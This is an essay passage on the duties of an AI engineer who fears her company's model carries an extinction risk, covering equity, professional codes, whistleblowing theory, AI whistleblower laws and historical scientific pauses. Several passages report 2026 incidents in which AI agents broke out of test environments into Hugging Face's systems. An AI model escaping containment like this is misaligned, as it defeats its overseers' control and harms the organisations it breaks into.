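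One reader commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and thought Carlsmith should have considered working against the AI companies, perhaps by campaigning for a treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the arguments on each side were. Carlsmith had considered the case for working from outside. He argued that AI companies are well placed to share evidence of danger and support regulation, though he was wary of relying on Anthropic to do this if doing so would cripple its business. He also thinks Anthropic may reach a point where it should drop out of the race, but he does not say what would show that it had. That makes it hard for him or anyone else to tell whether he has stayed too long.

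*Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees of AI companies to resign at once, provides a resignation email, and says that the disaster will not happen if they quit. That might be true if nearly all of them left, but each reader can decide only for themselves. A commenter who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% replied with the replaceability argument, saying that a new employee would probably be almost as good at making AI more powerful but care much less about the danger. The commenter concluded that worried staff should stay until enough of them can press for a pause. This works only if they eventually do press for one. Until then, an engineer who stays for this reason and works on making AI more powerful is as useful to the company as one who isn't worried.

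### Shares in the company

Several readers of Carlsmith's post were more concerned about his pay. AI companies give many of their employees *equity*, a share of ownership that gains or loses value with the company. One reader argued that someone whose judgement might lead a company to delay a model should not stand to lose a fortune if it does. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest, because equity can bias what people believe and give them a reason to want something that is bad for the world. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He mentioned giving some of it away, having more freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

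Another Anthropic employee said equity hardly affected his decisions, and that his friends, status and secure job probably biased him more. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. Others thought that if colleagues bias staff more than money does, staff should guard against both.

An employee's interest in her own survival protects the public less than it seems to, even though she would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Suppose she owns $5 million of shares, and cancelling a launch would halve their value. If she values her life at $10 million, losing $2.5 million is as bad for her as a 25% chance of death. If she were completely selfish, she would want the launch to go ahead at any risk below 25%, including the 10% risk of the engineer's project.

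Companies could pay safety staff entirely in cash. Carlsmith pointed out that if the cash were worth less than the equity, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making AI more powerful, especially to researchers who care about both safety and money. Equity may even make safety staff more persuasive inside a company, because colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who will lose money if they act on it. Outsiders, however, have more reason to trust a warning or a reassurance from someone who owns no shares, because they cannot easily tell what is in the company's interest, and some already suspect that talk of extinction is advertising.

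## Checking what the profession requires

The duties considered so far apply to anyone who might endanger other people. The engineer may have further duties as a member of a profession, such as a duty to report a danger that she did not create and cannot remove.

### Why a profession might add duties

The usual arguments for such duties come from medicine. Patients cannot judge a surgeon's work, so a surgeon who notices that a colleague's operations keep going wrong may be the only person able to protect them. Patients also let surgeons cut them open because they trust surgeons to put patients first, and a surgeon who kept quiet to spare a colleague would abuse that trust. Finally, the state forbids everyone else to operate and lets doctors set many of their own standards. On this view, doctors have agreed to protect the public in return for these privileges.

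The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society of computing professionals, relies on similar ideas. In a letter introducing the ACM (2018) code of ethics, the society's president, Cherri Pancake, wrote that computing professionals understand computer systems well enough to be "the first line of defense" against misuse, and that society needs to be able to trust them. She also called the code a contract, but "among ourselves as professionals" rather than with society.

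The engineering ethicist Michael Davis has defended a similar view of codes. If engineers can expect each other to refuse dangerous work, an employer cannot easily replace the one who refuses first. Each engineer benefits from this arrangement, so it is unfair to break the code while others keep it. This partly answers the excuse that somebody else would do the job, because an employer would have nobody to hire if every engineer refused.

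The bargain is a poor basis for duties in AI research, because the state has given AI researchers no monopoly and anyone may train a model. Davis's argument is also weak there until most researchers accept a common code. The argument from knowledge is the strongest. The engineer knows things about her project that most people do not, whether or not she has joined a professional society. But the duty this creates is hardly special to professionals. Under ordinary morality, an off-duty plumber who smells gas should warn the neighbours, and his duty is stronger than a passer-by's because he knows what the smell means.

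### The engineering and computing codes

The US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If somebody overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". If her employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, she must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

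The first rule seems to cover an engineer whose managers decided to launch after she advised waiting three years, but it is less clear whom she should notify. A bridge engineer can go to the building inspector, but a new technology may not have one. The rule on withdrawing helps even less, because no agreed standards exist for a machine that might kill everyone. She may also worry about confidentiality, because one clause lets her reveal her employer's information when the code requires it, but a later clause forbids disclosing business or technical secrets without consent and makes no such exception.

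Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This is broader than the NSPE rule because it applies even if nobody has overruled the engineer. A 10% chance of extinction is certainly such a factor, but the promise does not specify whom she should tell.

The ACM code deals most directly with the engineer's situation. Computing professionals must report signs of risks that might lead to harm, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Before reporting a risk, they should assess the situation carefully, because misguided reports can also do harm. They must take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the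 system evolves in use, or not deploy it. For a system that could kill everyone soon after launch, reassessment might come too late, leaving only the option not to deploy it.

Under the same code, a professional may disclose confidential information to the appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a breach of the law or the code. Her own ethical judgement should be "the final guide" in deciding whether to accept an assignment, so she may refuse one that her employer considers safe. The code is weaker on intentional harm. Those responsible must make sure that the harm is ethically justified, but they can decide this themselves and need not convince anyone outside the project.

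None of these societies has much power over AI companies. ACM can take action against members who break its code, but only members agree to follow it, according to *Communications of the ACM*. A member whom ACM expelled could keep working. NSPE's ethics board publishes opinions on particular cases, but NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* says they are no substitute for legal advice. State boards can take away an engineer's licence under their own rules, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. Most AI researchers have no licence and belong to no body that could enforce a code against them.

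A professional society can still help someone who gets into trouble for following its code. *Engineering Ethics* describes Salvador Castro, an electronics engineer at Air-Shields who found a potentially lethal design flaw in one of the company's infant incubators. The flaw was cheap to fix, but the company refused, and it fired Castro when he threatened to tell the US Food and Drug Administration. In 2001 an IEEE society gave him an award for public service and promised to file a brief supporting him in court.

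### Whether scientists answer for what others do

Many people who build AI systems think of themselves as scientists, and scientists have an older argument that such duties fall on somebody else. In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that society, not the scientist, should be responsible for how people use discoveries. He thought scientists could not control those uses, and that making them try would take away the freedom that research needs. The biologist Lewis Wolpert later argued that reliable scientific knowledge has no moral value in itself and that ethical problems begin when people apply it, although he thought scientists should tell the public what their work might lead to.

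The separation makes sense for James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, more than six years before anyone knew that neutrons could split uranium. It makes less sense when the research itself is dangerous. The first atomic bomb test was an experiment, and if the air had caught fire, nobody would have had a chance to decide how to apply the result. Similarly, training a powerful AI system may be dangerous before anyone sells it.

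Heather Douglas replied to this defence in 2003 by distinguishing the duties of a role, such as a scientist's duty to report data honestly, from everyone's general duty not to be reckless or negligent. A role can relieve someone of part of the general duty, but only if somebody else takes that part over. Defence lawyers may keep a client's guilt secret because the legal system has prosecutors and judges to protect the public. Science has no equivalent arrangement for most research. Scientists could create one by letting outsiders with enough expertise watch their work and stop it if necessary, as ethics committees already do for experiments on people. Douglas thought scientists would find such control over all their research intolerable, and concluded that they must keep the general duty themselves if they want to keep their freedom.

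Her argument provides a practical test for the engineer, whose managers may tell her that the safety team or a regulator deals with catastrophic risk. The engineer can rely on that team or regulator if it has the information it needs and the power to stop a launch, much as a pilot relies on mechanics. If it has neither, nobody has taken over her duty. Avoiding negligence requires only reasonable care, so 1,000 employees need not each investigate every danger. Much of that care can consist of checking that someone competent is doing the job.

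The Australian philosopher John Forge went further in the case of weapons. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) and later work, he argued that designing weapons is wrong because it gives people the means to do harm, which is what weapons are for. Weapons can deter or defend only because they can do harm. A designer may intend her weapon for a just war, but the design will outlast that war, and she can't know who will use it later. Mikhail Kalashnikov said he created his rifle to defend his country, yet armed groups all over the world now fight with it.

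A country facing an invasion may need better weapons than it has. Forge's point about later uses does not fully answer this objection, because defeat can also have lasting effects. His argument from purpose does not apply to the engineer, since her machine is supposed to save lives, but his point about later uses does. Thieves or rivals could copy the design and leave out the safeguards, so a careful company cannot promise that everyone who uses it will be careful.

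### When to report a danger

Philosophers use *whistleblowing* for reports that go outside an organisation or around its normal chain of command. Richard De George set out the best-known conditions for justifying it in a 1981 paper on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture when it was hit from behind. On his account, whistleblowing is permissible when the first three of his five conditions are met, and a duty when all five are.

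| De George's condition | The engineer's position |
|---|---|
| 1. The product will do serious harm to the public. | She thinks it probably won't, but that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. |
| 2. She has told her immediate superior, who will do nothing effective. | She meets this if she asked for a delay and her manager refused. |
| 3. She has tried the other internal channels, as far as is reasonable. | She meets this if she has also gone to senior managers and the board. |
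| 4. She has evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. | She has an estimate that many other experts would dispute. |
| 5. She has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm at reasonable cost. | Rivals may carry on, and she may lose her career. |

De George's first condition should count serious risks as well as certain harms, because whistleblowers rarely know that somebody will die. A flawed incubator, for example, might never hurt a baby. If the engineer has also tried the internal channels, De George's criteria permit her to speak out.

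They probably don't require it, mainly because of the fourth condition. Castro could show a regulator a flaw in a machine. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, recalls that Frances Haugen had Facebook's own research on the harm Instagram did to teenagers. The engineer's 10% estimate is an opinion, and an impartial observer who compared it with others might conclude only that experts disagree. Events are unlikely to settle the argument either, because even if her figure is exactly right, there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen and her employer will say she was wrong.

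De George did not expect engineers to be heroes, and he concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public. He argued that their job was to inform their managers, not to insist that the managers accept their standard of safety. The NSPE code requires more of an engineer, who must notify an outside authority if managers overrule her and lives are in danger.

Davis objected in 1996 that De George's criteria do not fit many actual whistleblowers. His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly blew the whistle only when he gave evidence and documents to the official inquiry, too late to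 prevent the deaths. His case therefore fails De George's fifth condition, yet it is one of the standard examples of justified whistleblowing. Davis added that many whistleblowers expose fraud or waste that injures nobody, that they rarely succeed in preventing harm, and that they usually suffer badly for trying.

He proposed basing the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows if she learned it through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation, and believes that the organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks out. Both beliefs must be justified and true. This fits Boisjoly, because he thought his company was giving the inquiry a misleading account and that his silence would help it do so.

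Davis's theory suits the engineer better in one respect, because she does not have to show that anyone will die. Exposing people to the risk may itself be the serious wrong, so a probability can be enough, as long as she is justified in thinking that nobody may impose a 10% risk of extinction without consent. But she also has to be right about this, and she can't check whether she is. Two engineers with the same evidence and equally careful reasoning might reach opposite conclusions, and Davis's theory would then give a duty to only one of them.

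It is also unclear what she would reveal. Evan Hubinger has already said publicly that he puts the risk from AI above 10%. In the same statement, which Antonin quotes, he wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A similar estimate from another employee would add little. It would be more useful to report facts that outsiders can check but could not otherwise learn, such as a failed test that the company did not publish or an internal risk estimate much higher than its public one. Such evidence would also help her meet De George's fourth condition. If the evidence included instructions for making something dangerous, she should take it to an authority that can keep it secret, not to a newspaper.

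### What the law protects

An engineer who decides to report a danger will want to know whether her employer can punish her for it. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They consider it unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

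California has gone further than most states in protecting employees who report danger. SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company need not have broken any law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model evading human control or giving expert help with a biological weapon.

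These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and companies may not use contracts to stop them. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company, and must send them monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

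This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that courts may have to decide whom this includes, and an engineer who makes models more powerful could easily be excluded. Other employees are protected if they report a violation of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. Contractors have neither protection, although they often test models for danger. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments removed contractors from the bill.

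Even a protected report might achieve little. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law leaves employees with most of the moral responsibility for saying what the risks are. The extinction the engineer fears would easily pass the threshold of 50 deaths, but a 10% chance of it may not count as a "specific" danger unless she can also describe how it would happen. If her project involved viruses or the climate instead of AI, SB 53 would not protect her.

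The European Union protects more people but generally requires a suspected breach of the law. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an engineer could report a serious danger as a breach if her company had ignored it. She would have a weaker case if the company had studied the danger, taken some precautions and launched anyway. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer dismissed in California would probably find it hard to rely on any of these protections.

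In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader American bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about a violation of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay.

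Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to remove the bill's words about an appropriate response. With those words, a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded badly, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also note that the bill does not cover researchers at independent organisations that test a company's models, or stop an employer from using a worker's visa status against her.

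The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill was still unfinished in mid-November, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated measure from it (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

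Other proposals could weaken existing protection. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that two members of Congress released in June, has a section on whistleblowers but would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would override state laws too. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California employees could lose some of their rights unless Congress replaced them.

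SB 53 does not protect people who take their warnings to the public, and Grassley's bill would not either if Congress passed it. If the engineer told a newspaper that her company's lawful project had a 10% chance of killing everyone, neither would protect her from being fired.

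## Choosing whether to stay, speak out, leave or stop together

Suppose the engineer has told her managers what she thinks and they have decided to launch anyway. She can stay, speak out, resign, or try to get others to stop with her. People have tried all four, and their stories show what each choice can lead to, but not how often it works, because people remember these cases for being unusual. Nobody has counted the engineers who resigned quietly and changed nothing, or those who privately talked a manager out of a bad idea.

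### The physicist who left Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying in a conversation that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. The remark shocked Rotblat because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, but he stayed. According to The New York Review of Books, he asked to leave only at the end of the year, when James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that Germany had no serious bomb project.

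Before Rotblat left Los Alamos, its intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented most of it, but he had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and a box of his research notes disappeared on the way.

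His departure did not slow the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Because he had to hide his reasons, he could not persuade anyone to follow him. He moved into medical physics and spent much of the next sixty years campaigning against nuclear weapons. With the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others, he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

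Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory was right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists there had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

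This is Rotblat's account alone, written some forty years later, and some of his colleagues would have described themselves more kindly. Saving lives in the war with Japan was also a serious reason to stay. But anyone who put off the question until after the test or the end of the war was putting it off until the bomb existed. Rotblat had joined for a purpose that could end, and he noticed when it did. Even so, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

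### The researcher who resigned in public

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first main stage of building an AI model. He was free to explain publicly why he was leaving, and on 8 September 2026 he posted on X that he was resigning because neither company was acting responsibly. As Nolan reports, he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they believed they had to beat their rivals because none would be as careful. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

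He also gave up stock options that would have vested two months later, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The company went public that November in the largest offering on record, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, so he probably lost a great deal of money.

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Four days after the resignation, The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) described a bill from senators of both parties, including Ted Cruz, who had spent the previous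 year trying to stop states from regulating AI. The bill would let federal regulators require safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that in October the New York City Council, which was considering its own AI bills, arranged for Coxon to testify alongside representatives of AI companies.

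It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Many people were already worried because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident at about the same time. Coxon was also fairly junior, and KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* explains that his post gained attention after Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague, publicly agreed with it. Hubinger still worked at the company, so he could confirm what people there believed. His support and Coxon's departure together made the warning more convincing.

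In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon offered no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a danger, and no proposals that a regulator could act on. The reporter Ian Krietzberg said that Coxon was not a whistleblower, since he revealed nothing secret about either company. This is fair, and by De George's standard for whistleblowing, Coxon did not have the evidence to convince an impartial observer. But he was mainly trying to tell the public what many researchers already believed, and for that he needed colleagues' agreement more than documents. His post gave legislators very little to act on, though Forlini thought that its lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak.

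### Warnings from the Chicago laboratory

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago tried to influence the use of the bomb without leaving the project. One of them, the German physicist and Nobel laureate James Franck, had joined on the condition that he could present his views on using the bomb to someone at the highest level of government. In June 1945 he chaired a committee of seven that presented its views to the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote that they belonged to a small group who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and that this gave them a duty to speak.

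The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. It proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. Even if an arms race was inevitable, the report argued, the United States would do better to delay its start and build a larger lead. It predicted that the race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

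Their warning came too late to have much chance. The Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use it against Japan without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, and the committee confirmed its decision on 21 June, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Military censors later inked out a sentence of the report. Where it said the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, they changed "million" to "thousand".

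Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. In the *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and argued that the scientists would have less excuse for silence. Seventy people, including Szilard, had signed the petition by 17 July, the day after the first test. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Gene Dannen, in notes to his transcription of Szilard's text, describes official lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. He thinks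 officials probably used the lists to retaliate.

The scientists had followed the rules on secrecy, so the officials who received their views could ignore them without the public knowing. They had more success after the war, when they could speak openly. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the Franck Report, co-founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. The next year, after a campaign by scientists, Congress put atomic energy under civilian control. Franck's experience is discouraging for an engineer who hopes to stay and be heard, because he had arranged access to officials in advance and used it, but it made no difference. He might have had a better chance if he had gone to Washington before officials settled on a plan.

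### The July letter and the OpenAI dismissals

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The number had risen to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026) and nearly 1,400 by 9 September (KSL). Three former OpenAI researchers wrote in a letter published in October that 394 of the signatures came from OpenAI employees.

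The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This made the letter easy to sign, even for executives, because signatories gave up little. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help develop the means (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter showed that many insiders, including some of the most senior, thought a slowdown might be necessary. It left open when to begin one, which is where they are most likely to disagree.

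Speaking out is riskier when it involves specific facts. In early October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on commitments between companies to keep models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice if it is planning something harmful. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

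OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

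The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had been given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, they say, she reported it within minutes. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and they deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

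Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are defending themselves. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and his colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so the researchers may have sincerely thought they were doing their jobs, while their managers sincerely thought they had gone too far. They argue that if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, the remaining staff have to guess what is allowed. They fear that staff will then say less to each other and to outside experts. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

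Whoever was right, an engineer in a similar job should get written permission before she shares anything with an outside evaluator. The permission should specify what she may share and with whom.

### When biologists stopped together

If one person stops work, someone else may take her place. A whole field can avoid this problem by stopping together, as biologists have done more than once. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The group worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut, and about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Berg himself had already put off an experiment with a monkey tumour virus after a colleague objected.

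As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the 1974 call for a voluntary pause on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger. For riskier experiments, they recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought some experiments were still too dangerous to do at all. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules the next year and relaxed them later as the feared accidents failed to happen. Critics have complained that the scientists mostly regulated themselves, with little say for the public, and that the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

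Influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 did so at a later stage of the research, and achieved less. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each already made a virus based on H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. In January 2012, amid a public outcry, 39 researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that might make the virus more transmissible.

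The pause lasted a year, during which both teams published the results that had caused the alarm. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that colleagues in countries without suitable rules, including the United States, should keep waiting. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it could not undo the experiments or settle whether such research was worth the risk. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some of it for three years.

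The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the research. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, or fund attempts to, unless new evidence showed that the danger was not real. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

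Researchers discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The debate is now about how early to stop. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some could make long-lasting medicines, so the 38 scientists did not want to ban them. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, is a harder case because it would make such medicines easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell.

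### Why stopping is harder for AI companies

All three pauses had conditions in their favour that are weaker or missing in AI.

| Case | Who has to stop | Money at stake | Where the line is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories, mostly at universities | Very little at the time | Specific combinations of genes |
| Bird flu, 2012 | A few specialist laboratories | Mainly research grants | Making H5N1 more transmissible |
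| Mirror life, 2024 | A few groups, none of them close to success | Mainly grants and possible medicines | Making a mirror bacterium |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | A few leading companies, with others close behind | Trillions of dollars | No agreed line |

AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, because few companies can afford to train the most powerful models. But these companies are in rival countries, and others are not far behind. A pause among the leaders would therefore last only until somebody caught up, unless governments extended it to everyone.

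Money is a much bigger obstacle. Genentech, the first company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976, a year after Asilomar. Berg wrote in 2008 that most researchers in the 1970s worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many later worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at one that might exceed $1 trillion. Executives who stopped would have to justify it to investors, and their staff would lose money too.

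A biologist knows whether she is making bird flu more transmissible, but an AI developer may not know which training run will produce a dangerous ability, and the same run may produce useful ones. A limit on AI development based on computing power is easy to measure but becomes outdated as methods improve. If the limit is based on what a model can do, developers may not discover that a model has crossed it until afterwards.

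The engineer cannot arrange a pause between companies, but she may be able to organize her colleagues. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought back Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. He returned within days. The employees had good reason to think Microsoft would hire them, and they wanted their company to carry on, not stop. Still, the episode suggests that employees can overrule the people in charge if nearly all of the employees are ready to leave at once.

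Worried staff could make a conditional pledge. Each might promise to stop work on a launch if at least 100 colleagues made the same promise, so that nobody would have to act alone. If only 40 signed, none of them would have to stop. Signers would have to trust whoever kept the list. The threshold should depend on who signs as well as how many, because ten people who understand a vital part of the system may matter more than 100 whom the company could replace within a month.

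### Company leaders ask for a slowdown

Leaders of AI companies have begun to call for restraint themselves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its training, and Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

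In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws requiring leading companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. Governments could block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause, and his wait is far shorter than the engineer's three years. If research steadily halved her 10% risk over three years, 90 days of research would lower it only to about 9.4%, though companies would wait again before each large step.

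On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested setting the limits by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

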